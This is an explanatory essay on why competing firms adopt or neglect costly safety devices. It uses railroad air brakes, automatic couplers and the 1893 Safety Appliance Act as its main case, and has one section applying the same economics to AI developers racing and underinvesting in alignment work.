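# When costly safety technology spreads in competitive industries, with and without mandates

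## Why competing firms may leave out a safety device that works

By 1889 American railroads had put air brakes on nearly all their passenger cars but on fewer than 8 percent of their freight cars, as Usselman reports in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (1984). These brakes use compressed air, controlled from the locomotive, to stop every car. The same companies ran both kinds of train and had known for years that the brakes worked.

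Costly safety technology is any device or practice that reduces harm but requires its user to spend money, lose time or accept worse performance. Examples include air brakes, boiler inspections, airbags and table saws that stop on contact with skin. Some spread because they are profitable for the firms that buy them. Others work but are a bad purchase for the firm, so they stay rare until a law, a court, an insurer or a large customer forces firms to adopt them.

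### The adoption condition

A firm that thinks of buying a safety device compares the cost with its private benefit, meaning what the firm itself gains in savings, sales or avoided payments. External harm, which is harm to people whom the firm does not have to compensate, never enters the comparison. A firm that cares only about profit therefore adopts the device when

s + n(x) + L + d > c

with every term an expected value over the life of the device. On the right, c is the whole cost, including lost time and performance as well as the purchase price. On the left, s is the firm's own operating savings, such as less damaged cargo or a smaller crew.

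The term n(x) is the gain that depends on x, the share of other firms that have the device. American railroads hauled one another's cars, a practice called interchange, so a brake on one company's freight car did little good in a train of cars that lacked it. Usselman counts interchange among the main reasons freight trains lagged. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this kind of choice in general terms in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), a study of yes-or-no decisions in which each person's payoff depends on how many others decide the same way. The paper opens with an ice hockey player who told *Newsweek* that he wore no helmet because the other players didn't, and that if the league required helmets "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind."

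Liability is a firm's legal duty to pay for harm it causes, and L is the liability that the device lets the firm avoid. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes the two basic forms. Under strict liability, a firm pays for every accident it causes; under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard. If damages equal the harm and the court sets its standard correctly, either rule leads the firm to the level of care that minimises the total cost of precautions and expected harm. In practice, L is often far too small to produce that level of care. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives two reasons: the firm may be unable to pay for all the harm, and it may never be sued. Suppose a firm worth 1,000 runs a 1-in-100 risk of causing 10,000 worth of damage. The expected harm is 100, but the firm can lose at most 1,000,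 so its expected liability is only 10, or 5 if there is an even chance that nobody sues.

The remaining term, d, is the extra revenue from customers who will pay for safety, and it depends on what customers can see. In Shavell's model of identical competing firms, buyers who can observe each firm's risk add their expected losses to the price and choose the lowest total. Firms then take the right amount of care even without liability. If buyers know only the industry average, a careful firm can't charge more than a careless one, and without liability no firm takes care. If the victims are strangers, as when a company's truck hits somebody else's car, buyers have no losses of their own to weigh, so the incentive to take care has to come from liability.

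### Three devices that each cost 100

In a hypothetical industry, firms truck chemicals and sometimes pump cargo from one firm's tanker into another's. The firms can buy three safety devices, each of which costs 100 per truck.

| Device | s | n(x) | L | d | Private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak alarm | 90 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 120 |
| Matching hose fitting | 25 | 90x | 10 | 5 | 40 alone, 130 if all firms have it |
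| Crash valve | 30 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 90 |

Firms will buy the leak alarm on their own once they work out that it returns 120 for every 100 spent, mostly by reducing cargo loss. That can take a while. Usselman found that railroad managers did not fully understand how air brakes would affect their costs. A law could only get slow firms to adopt the alarm sooner.

The hose fitting prevents spills only when both trucks have it. A firm that buys it alone pays 100 for a benefit of 40, so it loses 60. If a share x of the other firms already have the fitting, the benefit is 40 + 90x, which equals the cost when x is two-thirds. The market is therefore stable either when no firm has the fitting or when every firm does.

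Moving from the outcome where no firm fits the device to the one where all do takes coordination. Suppose there are 31 firms of equal size. If 22 of them agree to buy together, each has 21 equipped partners and gets 40 + 63 = 103, a small profit. The other nine firms now each have 22 equipped partners, which raises the value of fitting the device to 106, so they follow without being forced. Heal and Kunreuther show more generally that when choices reinforce one another and one stable outcome is better for everyone, it is possible to tip a group out of the worse one. A trade association or one very large customer might manage this. A law would also work, and enforcement could stop once every firm had the device.

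The crash valve shuts off the tank when a truck overturns. It prevents an expected 120 of harm to people who live along the road, but they recover only a third of their losses in court, so L is 40 and the other 80 is external harm. Including the firm's savings of 30 and the 20 that customers pay, the valve is worth 170 to society. The firm gains only 90 of that, and the valve costs it 100. It therefore saves 10 by leaving the valve out, while the neighbours bear an expected 80 of uncompensated harm.

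No agreement among the firms will hold here, because each saves 10 by leaving the valve out whatever the others do. Schelling makes the same distinction between better outcomes that sustain themselves once people reach them and those that need coercion or an enforceable contract. Hockey had elements of both, because a player's fear of ridicule fades as helmets spread but a belief that helmets make you play worse does not. The tanker firms are a harder case in one respect. The hockey players would all have welcomed a rule, but the people who gain from the valve are outsiders, so the firms have no reason to make an agreement.

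The remaining options are to charge firms for the harm or to require the valve. A charge of 80, equal to the external harm, on every truck without a valve would raise the left side of the condition to 170. Courts would have the same effect if they made firms pay for all the damage. Unlike a requirement, a charge lets firms leave out the valve where it costs more than it is worth. If fitting one to an old tanker costs 200, the owner can pay the charge instead, which is the right outcome because the valve is worth only 170.

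A mandate is a legal duty to use a safety technology or reach a safety result by a set date. A design rule names the required device, while a performance rule names the result and lets firms choose the device. The U.S. Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, passed in 1893, contains both. From July 1895 it required grab irons or handholds on the ends and sides of every railroad car in interstate commerce, which is a design rule. From January 1898 it also required couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without stepping between the cars. This is a performance rule, because any coupler that did this would satisfy the law.

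A mandate changes a firm's financial calculation only through its penalty. The 1893 act set a penalty of $100 per violation. If the tanker firms faced a single fine of 100 per truck and inspectors caught one offender in twenty, the expected penalty would be 5, and firms would still save money by leaving out the valve. If inspectors caught one in five, the expected penalty would be 20, and leaving it out would cost more than fitting it. A mandate can also waste money if lawmakers overestimate the benefit. Had the valve been worth only 95 to society, requiring it would have wasted 5 on every truck.

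### What competition changes

A monopolist would also lose 10 by installing the crash valve, so competition does not create the problem. But the adoption condition leaves out conscience, which motivates some voluntary adoption (adoption that no law requires, whatever the firm's motive). Competition determines whether an owner can afford to act on conscience.

An owner who earns 50 per truck can spend 10 on the valve and still do well. If rivals without valves cut their prices until the margin before the valve is 5, the same owner loses 5 on every truck. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes this mechanism for child labour, bribery and accounting tricks. Conduct that cuts one firm's costs lowers the market price, so all owners earn less and will spend less on behaving well. Persuasion works on a company like Nike, which earns extra from its name, but fails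 on firms with nothing to spare. Shleifer also expects little from regulation where the state enforces it weakly, though he thinks competition improves conduct in the long run by making societies richer.

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) argues that the charge against competition is mostly wrong. In its model, good conduct loses a supplier more sales when competition is fiercer, but each lost sale matters less because the profit on it is smaller. The two effects cancel exactly if prices can move freely, a supplier's unit cost of behaving better does not change with its output, and suppliers weigh the harm they do by how much they sell. The exception is a supplier so scrupulous that its preferred conduct would make it run at a loss, which has to come down towards its rivals' standard. The two papers agree about such firms, and they matter for the crash valve because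 voluntary adoption of an unprofitable device depends on them.

Competition can also push firms to install the valve. Suppose someone starts publishing each tanker firm's spill record, and customers who dislike bad publicity raise d from 20 to 35. The valve now returns 105. A firm without it loses contracts to firms that have it, and loses them faster when competition is stronger. This is roughly what people mean by a race to the top, in which one firm's higher safety standard pushes its competitors to match it. It requires buyers who can see the difference in safety and care about it, and neither is guaranteed when the people at risk are neighbours rather than customers.

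### The same question about AI

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, or for checking that it does. Examples include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and having testers try to provoke bad behaviour before release. The alignment tax, c in the adoption condition, is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that comes with using such a technique. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a "computational and temporal burden" that slows development. The question today is whether frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, will accept this burden without being made to.

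In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue that customers, courts and regulators ordinarily give companies reasons to make safe products, but that each of these reasons is weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and developers can't always judge it either. Much of the harm would fall on third parties, and a big enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could pay. Regulators would need a detailed grasp of the technology, and the companies they regulate can move abroad.

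Developers may also cut safety work because they are racing each other, a situation that *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) had already modelled. If finishing first is worth more than finishing second, a developer that cuts its safety work to go faster improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. When all have cut, they stand about where they stood before, but with riskier systems. Unlike the tanker firms, the developers themselves would prefer the outcome in which everyone had taken care, which is why Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem.

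Some invented payoffs for two developers show what would have to change. Each gets 8 if both take care and 3 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 10 and the careful one gets 0. Each developer therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to these numbers: a larger gain from shared care (the 8), a smaller loss for the careful developer whose rival rushes (the 0), a smaller prize for rushing alone (the 10) and a worse result when both rush (the 3). The fifth is trust, the probability each assigns to the other's taking care. If the prize for rushing alone falls to 6, taking care is the better choice for any developer who puts that probability above 60 percent. The problem is then one of coordination, as with the hose fitting. If the prize stays at 10 but any developer that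 rushes is fined 4, rushing yields 6 when the other takes care and −1 when the other rushes. Taking care yields 8 or 0, so it is the better choice whether or not the developers trust each other.

Drug companies also gain by being early, but they don't race to the bottom in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and customers have already raised the minimum safety standard. They are cautious about how far an industry can raise it by itself. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, and they suggest this may be because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

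The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, as the paper acknowledges. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they do better. The paper calls it "far from a foregone conclusion" that the problem will arise at all.

Economists have since published enough other formal models of the race that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as familiar and sets out to measure its size. The models differ in their predictions. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms choosing when to release a technology that may prove catastrophic, with each firm liable for only part of the harm. A strong first-mover advantage can make both release too early. But if testing before release is imprecise, each may wait for the other to find out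 whether the technology is safe, and both then release later than would be best for their joint profits. Better-designed liability does not by itself stop firms from rushing, because it leaves the first-mover advantage in place. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation may be warranted where policymakers have no good way to reduce that advantage.

The result most favourable to competition comes from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents cost the agencies money, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from the others. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The provider may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth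 to the agencies. The analysis covers only lesser errors that annoy a paying customer, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice. It leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the victims would be strangers to the firm and the firm's own loss, L, could never exceed what it owns.

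## Air brakes on American trains, 1869 to 1893

### From hand brakes to the triple valve

Before the air brake, brakemen stopped trains by setting the brakes on one car at a time. They turned a handwheel at the end of each car to apply or release its brakes, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. On freight trains they did this from the roofs. Three or four brakemen might work a long train, tightening some brakes and loosening others as the slope changed. To reach the next car, they stepped over a gap of more than two feet while both cars swayed, sometimes at night and on ice.

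Hand brakes were also slow. Passenger trains that relied on them usually needed at least 1,600 feet to stop from 30 miles an hour, according to Prout's *A Life of George Westinghouse* (1922), an admiring biography by someone who had known him. After a head-on collision in 1866, Westinghouse began looking for a brake that the engineer could apply to every car at once. He considered a chain running the length of the train, but it would have too much slack. He then considered steam piped from the locomotive, but it would condense on the way. He got the idea of using compressed air from a magazine article about an Alpine tunnel, where it powered the drills. The first train with his air brakes left Pittsburgh in September 1868, and he received the patent in April 1869, aged 22.

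This first version became known as the straight air brake. A steam-driven pump on the locomotive filled a tank with air at 60 or 70 pounds per square inch. To stop, the engineer opened a valve that let this air into a pipe under all the cars. Under each car the air pushed out a piston, which pulled on the ordinary hand-brake gear. To release the brakes, the engineer shut off the tank and let the air in the pipe escape. The average stopping distance from 30 miles an hour fell to about 500 feet.

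The brakes could not work without pressure in the pipe. If a train broke in two, valves in the hose couplings closed and kept the air in the front half, but the runaway cars behind had no working air brakes.

Westinghouse's automatic brake, which he developed in the early 1870s, reversed the principle, so that a fall in pressure applied the brakes. Each car had its own small air tank and a triple valve, which connected the tank, the train pipe and the brake cylinder. A piston inside the valve had the pipe's pressure on one side and the tank's pressure on the other.

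While the train ran, the engineer kept the pipe full. Air passed through the triple valve into each car's tank until the two pressures matched, and the brake cylinder stayed open to the atmosphere, so the brakes were off. To stop, the engineer let some air out of the pipe. The higher pressure in the tank then pushed the valve's piston across. This closed the cylinder's outlet, cut the tank off from the pipe and opened a passage from the tank to the cylinder, so the stored air applied the brake. Refilling the pipe pushed the piston back, which released the brake and recharged the tank.

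If a coupling broke and the hoses pulled apart, air also escaped from the pipe, and the drop in pressure automatically applied the brakes in both halves of the train.

### One device in the same companies, with two outcomes

Railroads adopted the air brake quickly for passenger trains. By Prout's figures, 8,508 of the country's 14,055 passenger cars (61 percent) had the straight air brake in 1876. Usselman thinks the change from hand brakes to air brakes was virtually complete a year later, though he found no reliable national count from before 1888. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if many of the remaining cars already had the automatic version. By 1889, 7,706 of 8,079 passenger locomotives (95 percent) and 23,540 of 25,665 passenger cars (92 percent) had the automatic brake. (Usselman swaps the two percentages.) But fewer than 8 percent of freight cars had the automatic brake.

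Part of the difference is the size of the freight fleet, which had slightly over a million cars in 1889, about forty for every passenger car. But Usselman puts more weight on how the railroads ran their freight business, and above all on interchange, the practice of hauling other companies' cars. An air brake works only if an unbroken pipe connects it to the locomotive, so one car without a pipe disables the air brakes of every car behind it. A freight train made up of many companies' cars was likely to have such a car near the front.

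Suppose 8 percent of cars have air brakes and a yard crew puts together a fifty-car train in random order. The train will have four braked cars on average, but the engineer will be able to use an average of less than one-tenth of a brake, because the first car usually lacks the pipe. If 80 percent of cars have brakes, the train will have forty on average, and the engineer will still be able to use only about four. Crews could make many more brakes usable by putting all the braked cars at the front, but sorting cars takes time at every yard. Unlike the tanker firms' hose fitting, whose value rose steadily as other firms bought it, a brake on an unsorted freight train was worth almost nothing until nearly every car had one.

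Interchange also meant that a railroad might pay for a brake that other companies used, since its cars could spend weeks on their lines. Maintenance suffered for the same reason. Prout recalls that Westinghouse used to say "a freight car has no father or mother."

Managers also disagreed about what they would gain from a better brake. Its main commercial attraction was that trains could safely go faster, but it was unclear how much a faster freight train was worth. Usselman follows this argument through the letters of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad (the Burlington). Godfrey Rhodes, who was in charge of its locomotives and cars, collected testimonials about the brake from his subordinates in the spring of 1884, and his superiors debated the question that summer. Usselman's *Patents, Engineering Professionals, and the Pipelines of Innovation* (1999) describes the Burlington as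 a railroad that others in the West admired for its technical skill, in an industry whose companies shared technical knowledge quite freely.

Railroads bought air brakes for freight cars where speed or gentle handling was clearly profitable. The Pennsylvania Railroad put them on its livestock cars because the animals were a valuable cargo, and fast freight lines used them too. In the early 1870s the Central Pacific sometimes attached freight cars of fruit, salmon and silk to passenger trains, according to a historian's source notes at Stanford University. By then the Union Pacific would not allow a car without air brakes in a passenger train.

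The biggest early buyers were western railroads, including the Central Pacific, the Union Pacific, the Santa Fe and the Northern Pacific. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75 to 80 percent of its freight cars, according to another of the Stanford University notes. These companies' lines had mountain grades, where a train could run away for miles, so the brake was worth more to them. According to Prout, they also had fairly short, light trains and exchanged relatively few cars with other railroads. Usselman adds that common ownership among western companies made it easier for them to adopt the brake at the same time. In the adoption condition, their own savings, s, and the gain that depended on other firms, n(x), were both unusually high.

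Railroads elsewhere had to find a way to act together. The natural place to do so was the Master Car Builders' Association, a body of railroad officers responsible for cars, which had met since the 1860s to agree on standard parts that any company could repair. In the early 1880s it began to study freight brakes seriously, partly under pressure from L. S. Coffin, a state railroad commissioner in Iowa who was leading a popular campaign to get brakemen off the roofs and out from between the cars. Prout thinks the brake would eventually have become universal for technical reasons, but credits Coffin with forcing the companies to act together when they did.

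### The Burlington trials

An engineer used to passenger trains could mishandle the brakes on a long freight train. Prout describes an experimental run of fifty stock cars down the eastern slope of the Alleghenies. The engineer set the brakes and closed the valve, as he would have done with ten cars. Air then surged forward from the back of the pipe, raised the pressure at the front and released the brakes there. He tried three or four times, using up more air each time, until Westinghouse, who was in the cab, took over and brought the train down. Westinghouse and his nephew later designed a valve that evened the pressure along the train as it let air out.

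The Master Car Builders' committee on freight brakes decided it could not recommend a brake without elaborate comparative tests. With Rhodes as chairman, the committee held the tests on the Burlington railroad's line at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887. The inventors had to show that their brakes could control fifty-car trains.

Five brakes were tested in 1886. Three were buffer brakes, which had no pipe. When the locomotive slowed, the cars ran up against one another, and the pressure on each car's buffers applied its brakes. Buffer brakes were cheap in principle, but they jolted the trains so badly that the committee soon ruled them out. The other two were the Westinghouse brake, which used compressed air, and the Eames brake, which used a vacuum.

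The Westinghouse brake performed well in ordinary stops but failed in emergencies. Air left the pipe only at the locomotive, so the pressure fell at the front first and the last car's brake took about 20 seconds to come fully on. At 20 miles an hour, the front of the train could stop in about 15 seconds, while the rear cars were still rolling, and they ran into the cars ahead. The delay had mattered little on trains of ten passenger cars. The problem also occurred outside the tests. The Burlington's files from this period contain letters about shocks from managers of the Union Pacific, the Southern Pacific and the Santa Fe, all of which already used the brake. The committee declined to recommend any existing brake and invited everyone back the following spring.

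In the trials, crews also deliberately parted a 25-car train behind the thirteenth car, according to a 1904 account reprinted by Menrva Books (2012). An automatic brake could stop the detached cars, but the crew still had to keep the front half out of their way. On one run with the Eames brake, the engineer did not keep the front half moving because of a misunderstanding of orders, and the rear half ran into it and damaged two cars. On later runs the engineer held the front brakes off until the danger had passed.

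In 1887 Westinghouse introduced a "quick-action" triple valve, which let air out of the brake pipe at each car instead of only at the locomotive. The drop in pressure at one car triggered the valve on the next, and so on down the train, which cut the delay at the fiftieth car from 20 seconds to 6. The released air went into the car's brake cylinder, where it added to the braking force.

Westinghouse's company arrived confident, although it had been unable to test the new valve on a fifty-car train. But the individual brakes had become so much stronger that the shocks in the rear cars were worse than the year before, even though the delay was shorter. The stops threw observers down the length of the last car and broke at least one person's leg.

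Electricity seemed to be the answer, because a current could open valves along the whole train at almost the same moment. Westinghouse had brought electric valves as an alternative and used them to stay in the competition, though he did not trust them on cars that could stand on remote sidings for weeks. The Carpenter brake, which combined air and electricity, worked perfectly until its last stop, when a wire broke and it failed completely. The committee nevertheless reported that the best brake for long freight trains was one powered by air with electrically operated valves, and asked for more study of the electrical parts' reliability.

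Most of Westinghouse's colleagues thought he had lost. He went back to Pittsburgh and within about three months had a brake that worked by air alone. He removed a source of friction from the triple valve, widened the pipe from 1 inch to 1¼ inches, and enlarged the fittings to match. A sudden release of air at the locomotive now sent a shock wave along the pipe, which triggered the valves one after another. On a fifty-car train, about a third of a mile long, the last car's brake came on in about two and a half seconds. The signal to brake therefore travelled at roughly 700 feet per second, compared with less than 90 in 1886.

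From October to December 1887, Westinghouse sent a fifty-car train around the country to show it to railroad managers, reporters and the public in a dozen cities. In six of those cities, the train stopped from 20 miles an hour in an average of 794 feet with hand brakes and 166 feet with air brakes. Rhodes, who had watched the earlier failures, recalled that a stop no longer jarred the fiftieth car enough to upset a glass of water.

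In June 1888 the committee specified that a freight brake should stop fifty empty cars from 20 miles an hour within 200 feet on level track, without shock, and hold a train close to 15 miles an hour down a set slope. It also had to work at 70 pounds of pressure and connect to the existing Westinghouse hose coupling. The committee named no maker, so its standard resembled a performance rule, except that it fixed the type of coupling. No railroad was legally required to follow it. Westinghouse's brake already met all the conditions. A competitor later built a good business on a version that released the air outside the car, a method Westinghouse had thought of first but neglected to patent.

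Some railroads bought the new brake at once. The Bee Line, an Ohio railroad, had just built 25 freight cars with Westinghouse brakes when an Illinois newspaper announced a coming "revolution in running freight trains" on the line in November 1887 (report reproduced by ExplorePAHistory). Usselman concludes, however, that most companies equipped their freight trains only after the industry had worked out how to coordinate technical change. Westinghouse had understood from the start that his brakes had to be uniform, but he had to wait for the railroads to find a way to make them uniform.

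### Whether it made sense to wait

The economic historian Albert Fishlow argued in 1966 that the railroads had probably been right to delay. He compared air brakes with steel rails, which cost more than iron ones but lasted much longer and carried heavier loads. No law required steel rails, yet they made up about 80 percent of the track by 1890. In the 1870s alone, railroads paid more than $80 million extra for them, about what air brakes and automatic couplers together would later cost. The companies evidently could afford large investments and were willing to make them when they expected them to be profitable.

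Fishlow then estimated what the railroads of 1910 would have lost without air brakes and automatic couplers. He assumed that their trains would have run a third slower. The longer hours on each trip would have added $113.7 million a year to crews' wages, and the railroads would have needed $4.9 million more for rolling stock, but slower trains would have burned $42 million less fuel. The net loss was about $77 million a year, enough to raise railroad rates by 3 percent. Steel rails saved more than twice as much through longer wear alone. Fishlow left safety out of the estimate because railroads' total losses from accidents were only $50 million in 1910 and he could not tell whether slower trains with worse brakes would have raised or lowered those losses.

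The devices cost about $80 million to install. On Fishlow's figures, a 3 percent saving means they would have paid for themselves in little more than a year at 1910 levels of traffic, leaving aside upkeep. Locomotives covered just over half as many miles in 1890, so the payback then might have taken two years. Installing them would have been an excellent investment for the industry as a whole, even if it was a poor one for a company whose neighbours had not done the same.

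The saving in this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumed loss of speed, and Fishlow himself called a loss of one-third generous. Trains in 1910 were much heavier than in 1890 but went at about the same speed, so hand brakes may not have slowed the lighter freight trains of 1890 by much, in which case the saving that year might have been close to zero. Plausible estimates therefore range from a two-year payback to almost no return.

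This wide range supports Usselman, who accepts that Fishlow may be right in hindsight but finds no sign in the managers' public or private discussions that they understood this at the time. Aldrich (2003) observes in a review of Usselman's later book, *Regulating Railroad Innovation*, that Usselman focuses more on the process of innovation than on its economic causes and consequences. Usselman explains how managers made the decision but offers no rival estimate of whether it was correct. Uncertainty was also a rational reason to wait, particularly when other companies and Westinghouse himself were paying for the experiments.

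The delay before the autumn of 1887 has a simpler explanation, because no brake on the market could make an emergency stop with fifty cars without endangering the cargo and the people in the rear. Only the delay after that needs an economic explanation, since by then the device worked and the Master Car Builders had set a standard for it.

Fishlow doubted that interchange could explain it, since many railroads were large enough to run plenty of traffic in their own cars. The western railroads can't settle the matter, because they had both steeper hills and less interchange than the others. But the arithmetic of mixed trains suggests he underestimated interchange. A large railroad could keep its braked cars together, as the Pennsylvania could with its livestock, but the full benefit required doing so for most of its freight. The brake seems to have resembled the hose fitting more than the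 crash valve, with the added difficulty that nobody knew exactly how much it was worth.

### How far adoption had gone before the law

In 1889, two years after Westinghouse's tour, fewer than 12 percent of all American cars and locomotives had train brakes, according to official figures quoted in Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*. That figure includes passenger trains, so it overstates progress in freight. By 1890 a little over half of freight locomotives had air brakes, but fewer than one in ten freight cars did, and much of the equipment belonged to four western railroads. Many locomotives could therefore supply compressed air to trains in which hardly any cars could use it. Railroads told Congress that they were adopting safety devices at a satisfactory rate. The statistician of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, replied that the facts did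 not support them, and in 1893 Congress made power brakes compulsory.

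## Automatic couplers and the Safety Appliance Act of 1893

The law that made power brakes compulsory also changed how railroad workers coupled cars. In 1893 coupling and uncoupling killed 310 of the country's 179,636 trainmen and injured 8,753, or about one in twenty (McDonald 1993, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*). By then American railroads had used a safer coupler on passenger cars for almost twenty years.

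### The link and pin, and Janney's knuckle

For most of the nineteenth century, freight cars used link-and-pin couplers, with a hollow metal socket at the end of each car. To join two cars, a brakeman stood between them as they came together and guided an oblong iron link from one socket into the other. He then dropped a pin through a hole to hold the link in place.

*To Strike Is No Remedy* (2025), a blog article on the Senate hearings of 1890, describes the dangers of coupling cars by hand. The sockets could crush the brakeman's fingers if he was slow to let go of the link. Many cars had heavy wooden blocks above the socket, which could crush his chest. The moving car usually pushed the standing one back two or three feet, and he had to walk along with them or the brake beam under the approaching car could catch his ankle and break it. He also did this work at night and in the rain, by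 the light of an oil lantern.

Eli Janney, a Virginia shop clerk and former Confederate officer, patented a better coupler in 1873. He got the idea from hooking his fingers together, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*. His coupler has a hinged hook called a knuckle. Before the cars meet, a brakeman makes sure the knuckle on the waiting car is open and its locking pin is raised, then stands clear. The closed knuckle on the moving car strikes the open one, which swings round and grips, and the pin drops to lock it.

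The new coupler also had commercial advantages, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Hiles* (1996). The old links and pins came in no standard size, so crews sometimes spent hours finding ones that matched, and the parts were often lost. The loose links also left so much slack between cars that air brakes worked poorly on freight trains.

Slack did make a heavy train easier to start, as Webb notes. Lorenzo Coffin, the Iowa railroad commissioner who had campaigned for freight brakes, rode test trains to find out how much this mattered. In *Safety Appliances on the Railroads* (Coffin 1908), a memoir he wrote from memory in 1902, he reports that a locomotive could haul as many cars with tight couplers as with loose ones.

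### Why one railroad gained little by switching alone

The Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested Janney's coupler in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars within four years, but kept links and pins on its 5,000 freight cars. Its parent company, the Pennsylvania Railroad, adopted the coupler for passenger cars in 1876 and also did not convert its 13,697 freight cars. Invention & Technology attributes the difference to the interchange of cars between railroads. Passenger cars rarely left their own railroad, so a company could convert them without waiting for other railroads, but freight cars had to couple with other railroads' cars.

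Suppose a quarter of all cars have the new coupler and cars meet at random. Both cars will have it in only one meeting out of sixteen. In nine, both will have links and pins. In the other six, one car will have the new coupler and the other will have links and pins, and a brakeman will still have to step between the cars.

These mixed couplings seem to have been the most dangerous. Janney's knuckle had a notch for an old-fashioned link, but the notch was hard to use. Trainmen's representatives told a Senate committee that the variety of couplers had made their work more dangerous. Suppose that a mixed coupling was one and a half times as dangerous as an old one and that joining two new couplers was perfectly safe. Total danger would then have been an eighth above its starting level with a quarter of the cars converted, and would not have fallen back to that level until half were. The safety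 part of n(x) in the adoption condition may therefore have been negative for the first railroads to switch.

Inventors had patented more than 900 car couplers by 1875 and more than 4,000 by 1887. The Master Car Builders' Association, which also ran the freight brake trials, began to study couplers in earnest in 1885 and chose Janney's type as its standard two years later. In 1888 the manufacturer of Janney's coupler gave up part of the patent so that competitors could make compatible ones. As Webb explains, the standard covered only the outline of the parts that met, and makers could design the rest as they liked. But no railroad had to follow the standard, and fewer than a tenth of freight cars had safety couplers in 1888.

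Several states passed coupler laws, with poor results. *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (McChord, 1913), a speech by a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), argues that these laws made matters worse because they led railroads to adopt different couplers in different states, even though cars travelled between states. No state had power over the cars that came in from its neighbours.

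Liability gave the railroads hardly any reason to act. Courts usually ruled against an injured worker who had known of the danger, had been partly at fault, or had been hurt through a fellow employee's mistake. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* reports that surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of fatally injured workers' families received anything. It puts the usual cost of a death to a railroad at perhaps $200.

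This lets us estimate L, the liability that a coupler might have saved. By McChord's figures, coupling killed 433 railroad employees and injured 11,277 in 1893. Even if every injury had cost the railroads as much as a death, the total would have been $2.3 million a year, or $1.80 for each of the 1.3 million cars and locomotives. Witnesses at the 1890 hearings put the cost of converting a car at close to $100. A railroad would have needed more than fifty years to recover that in avoided payments.

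### Coffin, the unions and the first national figures

Coffin became a railroad commissioner in 1883, when Iowa's commission did not investigate the deaths of trainmen because it regarded them as an unavoidable part of the job. He wrote to every religious and family newspaper in the country, posting more than two thousand letters in one day, and spoke at the Master Car Builders' conventions year after year.

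At the Burlington brake trials, Coffin overheard somebody ask Godfrey Rhodes, the committee's chairman, why the railroads were paying for such expensive tests. Rhodes answered that people like Coffin would soon bring about a law, and that the companies wanted to know "what it will be safe to buy." If Coffin remembered this correctly, some of the railroads' seemingly voluntary preparation was a response to a mandate they expected.

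He had no national casualty figures, so he scaled up Iowa's by the length of the country's track. A railroad official pointed out that he should scale by the number of locomotives instead, since eastern lines ran far more trains per mile. The new total was so high that he was afraid to publish it. When he presented his findings to other states' commissioners in Washington, they protested loudly. Kentucky's commissioners then collected their own reports and conceded a year later that the Iowa figures were too low.

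The national statistics that the ICC began publishing in 1889 and 1890 settled the argument about the scale of the danger. Of every thousand American trainmen, 8.52 died at work in 1889. Coupling caused 1.73 of these deaths. Falls from cars and collisions with overhead obstructions, mostly from working the hand brakes, caused another 3.25, although coupling injured more men. President Benjamin Harrison took up the cause and told Congress that railroad workers faced as much danger as soldiers in wartime.

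Historians disagree about how actively the unions supported safety laws. Invention & Technology calls the railroad brotherhoods "surprisingly passive", while McDonald has them strongly in favor. The two descriptions may fit different years. By 1890 a representative of the Brotherhood of Railroad Brakemen was telling senators that for his members, "To quit is starvation, and to continue is death." Coffin later persuaded the brotherhoods' conventions to pass resolutions for a federal law. When southern railroads got employees to send telegrams against the bill, he put a pamphlet containing resolutions from unions with more than 100,000 members on every congressman's desk. The House passed the final version of the bill by 181 votes to 85.

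### What the railroads objected to

Most of the executives who testified accepted that automatic couplers were desirable but objected to a law requiring them. George Roberts, the Pennsylvania Railroad's president, told a Senate committee that his company was already fitting couplers and brakes as fast as it could and would finish before the bill's deadline. One senator was so convinced that he got up to leave without hearing the other side.

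The Pennsylvania Railroad's policy was to fit automatic couplers to every new car and to every old car that came in for repairs. Five years after the act passed, it had equipped only about half its cars and asked for five more years, citing hard times. The first railroad listed on the petition for more time, the Chicago and Alton, had paid an 8 percent dividend every year since 1888. Coffin, who reports both cases, was hardly neutral, but Roberts's forecast was plainly wrong.

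Lobbyists also told Congress that the bill would cost $25 million to $30 million and bankrupt the industry. The true cost was probably higher. Converting a million freight cars to the new coupler at $100 each would have cost $100 million, and Coffin later put the combined cost of couplers and brakes at no less than that. The railroads had a stronger argument about timing, because they needed durable couplers and skilled workers to fit them, and rushing to buy whatever was available could have put many bad couplers into use.

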